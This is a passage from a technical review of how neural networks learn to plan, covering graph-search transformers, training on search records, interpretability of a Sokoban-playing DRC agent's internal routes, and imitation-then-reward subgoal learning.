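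*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers gave small transformers a graph, a start and a goal, and trained them to predict only the next point on a path, with no part of the answer available to copy. One network trained on graphs whose points were connected at random, so the goal was usually one or two steps away. It did badly even at distances it had sometimes met in training, such as five steps. A second network, trained on graphs with an even mix of distances and few useful shortcuts, was nearly perfect on every type of graph the researchers tried.

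A third network, trained on star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms, did reasonably well on the evenly mixed graphs, so a network can sometimes learn the first step of a star. But Saparov and colleagues used 883 million examples and let every token attend to every other, whereas tokens in GPT-style networks can attend only to earlier ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cautions that success on path-star graphs with unrestricted attention doesn't show that ordinary language models can learn them.

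The networks that learned to search did so from every point in parallel. For each point, the network starts with the set of points directly connected to it, and each layer can merge that set with the set of a point it already reaches. In the small graph, S reaches D and E reaches F after one round. Joining such stretches lets each layer roughly double the distance covered. The researchers found this method in the networks' computations for almost all the examples they analysed. The networks didn't always merge the largest sets available, which may be why one trained on distances of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but no further.

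Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. Larger networks didn't learn more reliably on graphs of up to 31 points. Networks that wrote out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up, needed fewer layers, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. All these networks were tiny compared with typical language models, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones, or training that moves from easy to hard graphs, would do better.

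Harder training examples can make a network less likely to learn to search. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer that decides whether two points in a graph are connected. They prove that $L$ layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$, which is 27 for three layers. Training examples within this limit push the network towards an exact method, while larger graphs push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. Restricting the training data to graphs within the limit led both simplified and standard transformers to learn the exact method.

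According to *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), networks trained on paths also perform substantially worse when they have to join segments from several paths to work out that one point can be reached from another.

### Repairing the path-star failure

The path-star failure still holds for ordinary next-token training, but later researchers have found several ways to avoid it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, because a transformer can represent the solution and learn it under a slightly different objective.

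One such objective is multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several future tokens at once. At S, the network must predict D, E and F before it has seen D. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this succeeds on star graphs where next-token training fails, and that it also does better on logic problems and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports success rates close to 100% on every shape of path-star graph it tested.

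*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training data but keeps the usual objective. It inserts a later point on the path into the text as a subgoal, so the network might write E before it has to choose D. On two-armed graphs with long paths, one version could solve the task using subgoals it generated itself.

None of these repairs requires a record of dead ends, because a finished path contains enough information to learn backward chaining as long as training connects the later points to the first choice. A search record makes that connection explicit, but the sequences are much longer.

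### Copying the steps of a search

The best-known experiments with search records date from 2022 to 2024. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) recorded a breadth-first search, which explores all routes outward at the same rate. In the small graph, the search would mark S, then A and D, then B and E, then C and F, and would trace the route back to S once it reached the goal. At each stage, the researchers saved a map of the points visited and the moves that reached them. Their network learned to produce each map from the previous one and to choose its action from the final map.

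In the procedure cloning experiments, agents trained on at most 40 mazes and were tested on ten new ones. Ordinary behaviour cloning never reached the goal in new 32-by-32 mazes, although it almost always succeeded in the mazes it had trained on. Procedure cloning generalised to the new layouts, with a reported accuracy of 100%.

Another agent had the same kind of search data, but it learned to predict the search map only as a side task and chose its action separately. The side task helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, so learning to predict a search isn't enough unless the agent uses the prediction to choose its action. Procedure cloning ensures this by applying the network repeatedly to its own output until the traced route reaches the agent. The designers wrote this loop, so the network only had to learn the step it repeats.

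Yang and colleagues recorded much less of the search in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They kept only the best line of moves from each Monte Carlo tree search and the game image at the end of that line. The network predicted that image first, then the moves in reverse order, back to the current one. Procedure cloning did better than the forms of behaviour cloning they compared it with, even though it had no record of rejected moves. On the small graph, this would mean writing F, E, D before moving, much like the reversed paths that helped the path-star networks succeed. Some of the benefit of a search record may therefore come from putting useful intermediate steps before the action, rather than from including dead ends.

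### Writing a search as text

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, recorded each step of a search as tokens. They used $A^*$, an algorithm that keeps a list of places to explore and always takes the one with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated distance to the goal. When the algorithm added a place to the list, the record gained the word "create", the place and its two numbers. When it explored the place, the record gained "close" and the same details. The finished plan came last. They trained one network to write the record and the plan, and a comparison network to write only the plan.

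In mazes, search records helped most when training data were scarce. With 100,000 examples or fewer, the solution-only networks did far worse than the search-trained ones, and even the smallest search-trained network, with 15 million parameters, outperformed a solution-only network with 175 million. With enough data, the solution-only networks caught up with the weakest of the search-trained ones. The search-trained networks could reproduce $A^*$'s search exactly in more than 90% of new mazes, which often meant writing thousands of tokens without a mistake.

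The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives results for 200 new puzzles.

| Training data | Parameters (millions) | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search records | 45 | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Solutions only | 175 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search records | 175 | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solutions only | 757 | 96.5% | 92.2% |

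At 175 million parameters, networks trained on search records solved no more puzzles than networks trained only on solutions, and were only modestly better at finding the shortest solution. So a network doesn't need to see a search to do well at Sokoban, though we can't tell from the scores whether the solution-only networks planned internally or learned good habits.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a larger difference in Countdown, a game in which a player might make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by calculating (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). The researchers generated 500,000 searches with 12 simple strategies, some breadth-first and some depth-first. The text of each search included each set of remaining numbers, the operations tried, the returns to earlier positions and the checks against the target. It left out the scores the strategies used to decide which options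 looked promising.

Only 57% of these searches reached the target, whereas the comparison network trained on a correct, direct solution to every problem. The search-trained network still solved 51.27% of problems with new inputs, while the comparison network solved 25.73%. Both had 250 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps. The search-trained network's own searches didn't closely match any single strategy, so it wasn't simply replaying one of the programs that generated its training data.

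*Thought Cloning* (2023) compares the benefit of such records with that of extra capacity. Its agents learned from artificial demonstrations of both actions and thoughts in BabyAI, a simulated world with written instructions. They did better than behaviour-cloning agents that had room for internal "thoughts" but were trained only on actions. An agent with room for intermediate steps can still fail to learn useful ones from actions alone.

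### Learning from their own successful searches

Both text-based projects then trained networks on a selection of the networks' own outputs. Lehnert and colleagues sampled 32 searches for every Sokoban puzzle in the training set. If the shortest one found an optimal plan and was shorter than the original search, it replaced the original in the training set. They trained the network further on this new set and repeated the process. They called the result Searchformer.

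After three rounds, the 45-million-parameter network solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, up from 90.8%, and its searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of $A^*$. Nearly all the gain in optimal solutions came in the first round. After that, that percentage stayed between 93.4% and 93.7%, while the searches continued to get shorter.

Gandhi and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, STaR, the network attempted the training problems and then learned from 100,000 of its correct searches. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if a search $\tau$ reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. Training on the successes pushes the weights in the direction

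$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right],$$

which is a policy gradient with success in place of the advantage. The match is exact, apart from scale, only for a first step from the network that produced the samples. But it shows how imitation of selected outputs can do much the same work as reward. The second method, called APA, was reinforcement learning proper, with a reward that depended on correctness and length.

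Three rounds of STaR raised accuracy on new inputs by about 5 percentage points, and APA raised it by about 6. The improved networks made fewer arithmetic errors and reached the target after visiting fewer positions. They also solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve. Both methods shifted the networks towards positions that score well under one of the two scoring rules used to generate the training data, which rates positions by how close their numbers are to factors of the target.

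This is relatively direct evidence that reward strengthens planning subroutines. The networks could already explore, back up and check for the goal before selection by outcome began, and they did so more efficiently afterwards. But the demonstrations had spelled out each of those operations, so the experiments don't show that reward would strengthen a search that a network had developed internally while learning from finished paths.

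*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a later method for helping the network when its Countdown search goes wrong. The method inserts the next step of a known solution into the search, and the network continues from there. If the network misses the following step, the method inserts that one too. The training data can then include successful searches that the network would rarely have produced unaided.

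### Search in text and search in activations

Writing out a search lets a network use its earlier output as memory. To extend a path, it reads the last position and finds the next step, so the length of the path no longer depends directly on the number of layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that finds a path from root to goal by writing the route from goal to root and then reversing it. By contrast, Brinkmann and colleagues' network had to fit its backward chain into a single pass for each prediction, so it needed several layers and fell back on heuristics when the goal was too far away.

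Records of a full search can be very long. In Lehnert and colleagues' work, they may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Gandhi and colleagues limited Countdown to four starting numbers partly because searches with five could run to 60,000 tokens.

Some of the evaluation still happens in activations. In Countdown, a reader can follow the check that 18 equals the target, but the text doesn't include the reasons for trying one sum before another, so any estimate of which sums are promising must be internal.

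The final plan may also depend less on the written search than it appears to. Lehnert and colleagues' network can attend to the puzzle itself when it writes its plan, and networks trained only on solutions could often solve a puzzle from its description alone. One could test whether the plan depends on the search by changing a step in the record and leaving the puzzle the same. This isn't a concern in procedure cloning for mazes, because the agent takes its action from the last search map.

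## Planning learned by reinforcement without demonstrations

The networks that complete couplets, play chess and trace paths through graphs learned by copying a planner's output, such as human writing, an engine's choices or a solved puzzle. To find out whether a network needs such examples to learn to plan, researchers have studied agents that start with random weights and learn only from reward. The best-studied of these agents play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid.

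### Why Sokoban requires foresight

Bush and colleagues use a version with four boxes and four targets among the walls of an 8 by 8 board. On each turn the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Moving into a box pushes it one square further if the next square is free. The agent can't pull a box or push two at once.

Many mistakes are therefore permanent. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves every large level quickly.

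The agent receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Suppose a corridor has one target at its entrance and another box and target at its far end, and the agent stands beside a box just outside. Pushing the near box onto the entrance target earns +1 immediately but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent should push the near box out of the way and go in to place the far box first.

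Training favours the patient choice only if later rewards are not discounted too heavily. Bush and colleagues discounted rewards by 3% per step, so a bonus of 10 that is forty steps away is worth $10\times0.97^{40}\approx3$ now, which is still more than the reward for the hasty push.

### A network shaped like the board

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). DRC is model-free, but its trained agents rivalled agents with a world model and a search procedure. They also handled Sokoban puzzles with more boxes than they had seen in training, and did better when given extra time before their first move. Guez and colleagues took this behaviour as a sign of planning, although a good set of habits might also explain it.

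The DRC's memory is a stack of grids. In the agent that Bush and colleagues study, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square by reading that square and its eight neighbours, and it uses the same weights everywhere on the board. The agent runs the whole stack three times before each action. If $i_t$ is the encoded board at step $t$ and $s_{t,n}$ is the state of the memory after the $n$th pass, then

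$$s_{t,n}=f_\theta(i_t,s_{t,n-1}),\qquad n=1,2,3,$$

and the memory carries over from one step to the next. A shortcut also sends a summary of each whole grid to all its squares.

This design suits Sokoban unusually well. The network can store "push the box right from here" at the memory location for that square. A push works the same way everywhere, so a rule learned in one part of the board applies in every other part. Repeated passes let the network extend a path by applying the same rule again. The designers did not specify what a plan should look like, how to extend one or when to abandon it.

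Bush and colleagues trained their agent with an actor-critic method for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels. The agent never had to predict the next board and never saw another player's moves. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

### Reading the agent's routes

For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five possible answers gives a macro F1 of 0.93 for box pushes using second-layer activations, compared with 0.25 for the same kind of probe on the raw board. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 0.86 and 0.23.

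The raw-board probe is a weak baseline because its input is the contents of only one square. When the probes were given a three-by-three patch, the raw-board score for box pushes rose to 0.52, while the score from the agent's activations rose only to 0.95. The agent had already gathered information about distant walls and boxes and stored the result at the relevant square.

The decoded arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, which computer scientists call bidirectional search. Several routes grew at the same time. The routes also changed when they conflicted. In one level, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target. One of them could reach no other target, and a couple of passes later the plan had reassigned the other box.

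Some of the best examples come from boards unlike any in training. When the researchers removed the agent from the board, routes from boxes to targets still appeared in the network, which is hard to explain if the arrows only record movements the agent is about to make by habit. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed to use it in only three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

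### More time for longer corridors

If the agent searches step by step, it should take longer to find distant consequences. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels like the corridor example, varying the corridor's length and holding the agent still for up to five steps at the start. The agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, 2 squares long, without any extra steps. For corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three extra steps to solve at least half.

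In the longest corridors, the agent's decoded plan at first ran straight into the box at the entrance. Following it would have pushed the box onto the target and blocked the way. During the extra steps, another path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When this path reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent pushed the box aside.

Longer corridors need more computation, which a general benefit from extra computation would not by itself explain. The result also fits the overall pattern on ordinary levels, where probes predicted the agent's eventual route more and more accurately over the fifteen extra passes.

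### Rewriting a route

To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. The agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route in the first set, and push one box along a short or a long route in the second. They steered the agent by writing "never" onto the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one, and counted a success only when it solved the level by the long route.

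| Layer changed | Agent's route, plan vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, plan vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. When the researchers stopped writing "never" on the short route, success fell, especially for the agent's route, so part of the effect comes from closing the short route rather than opening the other. The evidence is clearest for box routes at the third layer, where the plan vectors worked about twenty times as often as the random ones.

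All these interventions made the agent play worse, so damage to the agent might still explain some of their successes. Bush and colleagues also tested 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. They inserted the part of the plan that a longer search would have found, such as an arrow leading into the corridor. With suitable settings, the agent then solved levels that it otherwise failed. Which layer worked depended on the arrow. At the second layer, an arrow for the agent's path worked well, but an arrow for the box worked no better than a random vector.

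The DRC agent therefore meets the condition on which the chess network, Leela, was weakest. Cutting a look-ahead connection in Leela often changed a move's probability without changing which move it chose, whereas changing the DRC agent's plan usually changed a whole sequence of actions, although only in levels built to offer two clear routes.

### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve only with five extra steps of computation. The probes' accuracy and this count rose together. Copies with poorly formed plans gained little from the extra steps, and the gain became reliable only once the probes could read the plans well. The copies that could use the extra steps to improve their plans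 also solved more levels with them.

The correlation makes it less likely that the agent learned to use extra time in some other way before it acquired plans. It doesn't prove that the plans produced the benefit, because many abilities improve early in training. Together with the corridor and steering results, though, it makes planning the best explanation of why the agent benefits from waiting.

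### Other networks and another game

The DRC doesn't need repeated passes to plan. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with nine layers and one pass per step. After 100 million steps of training, it solved 94.2% of new levels, and five extra steps let it solve another 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels. A version with one layer and nine passes solved 84.9% and gained only 0.8% from the extra steps. The probes could decode plans from both networks, and steering changed how both behaved.

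Bush and colleagues then trained a residual network (ResNet) with 24 blocks and no memory from one step to the next. Probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path up to about the sixteenth, so the network may plan the boxes' routes before the agent's path. But steering worked best at the first block, where the probes were less accurate, and the vectors had to be four times their usual strength. The result shows that an agent can learn to plan without recurrence. It doesn't show that an agent can do so without a network shaped like the board, because this ResNet still applied the same local rule across an 8-by-8 grid.

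The results from Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts, are much more tentative. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on it for 250 million steps, and the probes that had worked in Sokoban detected little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, showing connected paths that often led to a power pill or to a ghost the agent could eat. The paths changed more than in Sokoban, perhaps because the ghosts move. The researchers didn't report any steering in this game, so it isn't clear that the paths influence what the agent does.

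### How the network extends and corrects a path

Probes can show that a route grows without identifying the weights responsible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes those weights in another DRC, trained for 2 billion steps. Adrià Garriga-Alonso contributed to both this paper and the work of Bush and colleagues, so the two aren't entirely independent, but this paper examines a different network and uses a more direct method.

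The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box right from that square. When they erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

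Editing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using a probe. Editing the agent's movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% using a probe. The movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which lowers their success rate.

The network starts a route by activating the squares next to boxes and targets. Small sets of weights, the plan extension kernels, then copy activation from each square to the next one along. A simplified calculation shows how this joins a box to a target. Suppose a box on square 1 has to travel right to a target on square 7, so the plan needs a "right" arrow on squares 1 to 6. The board supplies an input of 1 at the box's square and at square 6, beside the target. On each pass, a square takes its own input plus 0.8 times the previous values of its two neighbours,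 up to a maximum of 1. (The numbers are invented, and the real network also has gates and separate forward and backward kernels.)

| Pass | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two ends meet on the third pass and then reinforce each other. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. These kernels are weaker than the straight kernels, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the route from extending too far.

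The same copying corrects a bad route. Suppose a box at a junction can go right or down, and the route to the right passes through one more square before hitting a wall. The "right" arrows have a value of 0.6 at the junction and on the next square, the "down" arrow has 0.5 at the junction, and the wall has −1. To keep the sum short, consider only the negative values, and let each square add the previous value of the square after it.

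| Pass | "Right" at the junction | "Right" on the next square | Wall | "Down" at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1 (its minimum) | −1 | 0.5 |

After two passes, "down" is stronger than "right". The arrows on a square also inhibit one another through the network's weights, so the strongest one suppresses the rest. The plan now goes down, and the network has backtracked without keeping a list of the routes it has tried.

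The researchers tested this account by changing the negative values at obstacles to positive ones. In one level, the network's planned route then went straight through the wall. Across a larger set of cases, the change worked 85.1% of the time in channels for the distant future and 48.9% of the time in channels for the next ten steps or so, where working meant that the neighbouring part of the plan didn't fade. The second figure may be lower because the short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, including competition between directions.

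Understanding the kernels also let the researchers fix a failure. On 40 by 40 boards, far larger than those in training, the routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent got stuck. The researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that maintain and extend the routes, which let the agent solve one such level. With more complicated routes, the stronger weights could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

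### Does a race between routes count as evaluation?

The network usually finds short routes because each pass extends a route by only a little, so a short one normally connects first and suppresses the others. To separate the effect of a route's length from that of how soon it connects, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

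The network therefore tests whether a route can get past the obstacles and picks the one that connects first or most strongly. It doesn't compare the total step penalties of the routes, even though every step reduces its reward. This satisfies the evaluation condition to a modest degree, because whether the network keeps a route depends on a prediction that a box can't move through a wall. The test is still much cruder than the position estimates in Leela's outer search.

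*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that searches with an objective of its own. The claim that it searches is well supported, but its objective is harder to identify, because its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search and not from any stored value. One could say that its objective is to find a connected route, but then the mesa-optimiser claim depends largely on how loosely one uses the word "objective".

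The account also doesn't explain some of the agent's behaviour. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, then returns to the first, and nobody has found what makes it switch. Moving the agent by one square or changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason.

### Why reward could build this planner

In the toy model of reinforcement, a planner whose parts were useful only together was hard to learn from reward. The DRC's planner may avoid this problem because its parts are useful separately. An arrow beside a box can guide the next push before the network has learned to draw longer routes. A kernel that extends the arrow by one square makes slightly longer pushes possible, and the network can then apply the same kernel repeatedly. The agent also receives a reward for each box on a target, so it can get some reward before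 it can finish a level.

The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the mutual inhibition between directions formed between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Its weights then grew stronger, but the pattern stayed the same. The paper also reports path channels, extension kernels and inhibition in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the result isn't specific to one training run.

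This is stronger evidence that reward can assemble a planner than any result from a pretrained model, which might already have had the parts. The random starting weights contained no knowledge of boxes or walls. But the designers built in a grid and local rules, so fewer planners could emerge from training than in a less structured network.

### Did AI agents rediscover the same plans?

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, from October 2026, appears to offer a separate check on the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans and how those plans guided its behaviour. The groups ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without web access. Du and Chung had divided the earlier findings into 11 parts, and the groups recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs.

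The AI agents were good at finding probes that could decode future actions, but weaker at explaining how the plans grew or at changing them. They didn't discover that the search runs from both ends. Rival research systems recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, largely because they chose early on to probe for unsuitable things.

The study adds little independent evidence of planning, though. Chung is an author of both papers, the experimental setup comes from the earlier one, and the scoring rewards agreement with its findings. The language models may also have seen the 2025 paper in training, although they didn't report bidirectional search, which suggests that they weren't simply copying it. The study supports the view that other investigators can repeat the probing results, but the five networks in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* are better evidence that the planning itself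 is reproducible.

### Learning when to imagine

The DRC agent had to develop its own way of looking ahead. Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar built one into their agent in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024). Their recurrent network had to find a goal in a maze and then return to it from different places. On each turn it could either move or request a rollout, an imagined run through the maze. The rollout used the network's own policy to choose moves and its own predictions of where they would lead. The result became an extra input to the next decision.

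A rollout took time that the agent could have spent moving, so it was worthwhile only if it led to better moves. The network learned to use more rollouts when it was far from the goal, and people playing the same game also paused longer there. An imagined path that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that path, while an unsuccessful one made it more likely to try something else.

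| | DRC agent | Agent of Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the designers | A memory shaped like the board, repeated passes, rewards | A rollout procedure, an input for its result, training in prediction, rewards |
| Learned | How to represent, extend and correct a route | What will happen next, which moves to imagine, when to imagine them and how to respond |

Jensen and colleagues' agent is therefore only a partial counterexample to the idea that planning starts with prediction. It had no demonstrations to imitate, but its training included a separate objective for predicting its surroundings. It learned from reward how to use a planning facility it already had. This is closer to the strengthening step in Pope and Turner's account than the DRC result is.

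In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC often pauses for a few steps before it acts, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses. It learned to pause even though each extra step loses it some reward and its designers didn't instruct it to spend time planning.

### Does a capable agent have to predict?

A theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 concerns what an agent must know, however it was trained. They consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It also accepts goals on request, including goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence. For every such goal $\psi$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must come close to the best possible chance of success:

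$$\Pr(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)\ge(1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\pi'\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

If the agent meets this standard for goals of more than one step, its policy contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. The bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the goal length $n$ grows, and it is smaller when the agent fails less often. The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals.

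The proof has the agent choose between goals. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and an observer wants to infer this probability from the agent's behaviour. The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can step left and then open the door at most $k$ times in ten attempts, or step right and then open it more than $k$ times. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a perfect agent steps right when $k=6$. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it steps left when $k=7$. The observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten.

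The theorem doesn't apply directly to the Sokoban agents. A Sokoban agent can't always get from one state to another, because it can't bring a box back out of a corner, and the DRC pursues one kind of goal rather than any goal it is given. The evidence that it predicts the effects of its moves comes from its kernels, which encode where a push will take a box.

The theorem also does not show that an agent plans. An observer reconstructs the model from the agent's choices over many goals, and those choices could in principle come from an enormous table of habits. But the theorem does imply that an agent can acquire predictive knowledge without being trained to predict, because one that became general enough through reward alone would have that knowledge.

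### Necessary or merely helpful

The DRC results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that reward can only strengthen planning machinery already learned through prediction or imitation. They barely weaken the more moderate version. Pope and Turner could accept that reward sometimes produces a planner from scratch and still expect this to happen much faster when a network can already predict the results of its actions.

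Sokoban is a favourable case for learning from reward alone because the agent could practise for hundreds of millions of steps in a simulator, the rules never changed, and the network had the same layout as the board. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages, so prediction and imitation may matter far more there. To measure how much they help, researchers could pretrain one group of DRC agents to predict the next board, train another to copy solutions, and start a third from random weights. They could then train all three on the same rewards and compare how many steps each needed before a readable plan began to control its moves.

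## Reward after imitation in navigation and robot agents

Researchers have also trained navigation and robot agents in roughly the order of Turner's diamond story, with prediction and imitation first, then reward. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the whole claim, because the researchers looked for reusable parts inside a network before reward training began.

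### Watching agents with unknown goals

The experiments used two simulated worlds. In one, an agent moves around a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares. Each task is a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. The walls, colours and starting point change position every time. In the other world, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant does the same on a 4 by 4 board with four colours, but has to control the torque at each of its eight joints.

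The network learned from demonstrators that had good routes to follow. For the grid, these were shortest paths computed with dynamic programming, which finds the best move from every square. The ant's demonstrator had learned from reward, with extra inputs that pointed along the shortest path. The recordings contained observations and actions, but no rewards or information identifying the task.

If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the demonstrator's action, the training loss was

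$$L(\theta)=\sum_{\text{recordings}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\ln p_\theta(a_t\mid o_{1:t})-\lambda\ln p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t})\Big].$$

The action term trains imitation, the observation term trains self-supervised prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The network predicts the next observation without receiving the next action as input, so it learns what the demonstrator is about to see. A planner also needs to know what would follow from moves the demonstrator doesn't make.

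### Reading and controlling a subgoal

In the grid recordings, the colours always came in four fixed pairs, such as colour 0 followed by colour 1, so each pair counts as one subgoal. For the ant, each colour is a subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the demonstrator's current subgoal from the grid network's activations. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for random guessing. No probe could be right every time, because routes to different colours often start with the same steps. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the demonstrator got further along its route.

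To test whether these representations could direct behaviour, the researchers froze the network and trained a small linear controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activations $e$ at one layer:

$$e\leftarrow e+U^{(g)}e.$$

They trained each controller on labelled recordings so that switching it on improved the network's predictions of a demonstrator pursuing subgoal $g$. Then they let the network act and switched the controllers on in the order a new task required.

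The new grid task had six pairs, twice as many as any recording, and every step from one pair to the next was a combination the demonstrators had never shown. The ant's task was also longer than its recordings and contained only new combinations. Agents with a controller near the middle of the network completed these tasks with a high success rate. Controllers near the output worked less well, although probes could still decode the subgoal there. The later layers may already have begun to turn the subgoal into a particular movement.

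Kobayashi and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ in the grid. Controllers handled the new task better when the network had some training in predicting observations, and with a very low $\lambda$ some networks failed to learn usable subgoals at all. This modestly supports the idea that networks learn useful mechanisms from prediction. But the researchers suspect that the complete failures are specific to their environment, and they always trained prediction together with imitation, so we can't tell what prediction alone would have contributed.

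### Finding the controllers without labels

People rarely label a recording with the demonstrator's subgoals. The researchers therefore added a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the frozen network's activations and generates controllers for it. It describes each controller with a code $z_t$ of eight numbers, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines when the code changes:

$$z_t=\beta_t\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}.$$

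Here $\tilde z_t$ is a newly proposed code. The old controller stays on when $\beta_t$ is close to 0, and the new one replaces it when $\beta_t$ is close to 1.

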